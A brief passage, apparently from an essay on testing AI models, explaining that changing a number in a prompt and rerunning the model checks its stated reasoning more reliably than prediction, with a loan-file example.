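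A tester can change a number in the prompt and run the model again, which is more reliable than any reader's prediction. The model's account can still save work. If a loan file contains two hundred numbers and the model's account lists the income as the number it used, the tester can change the income first.
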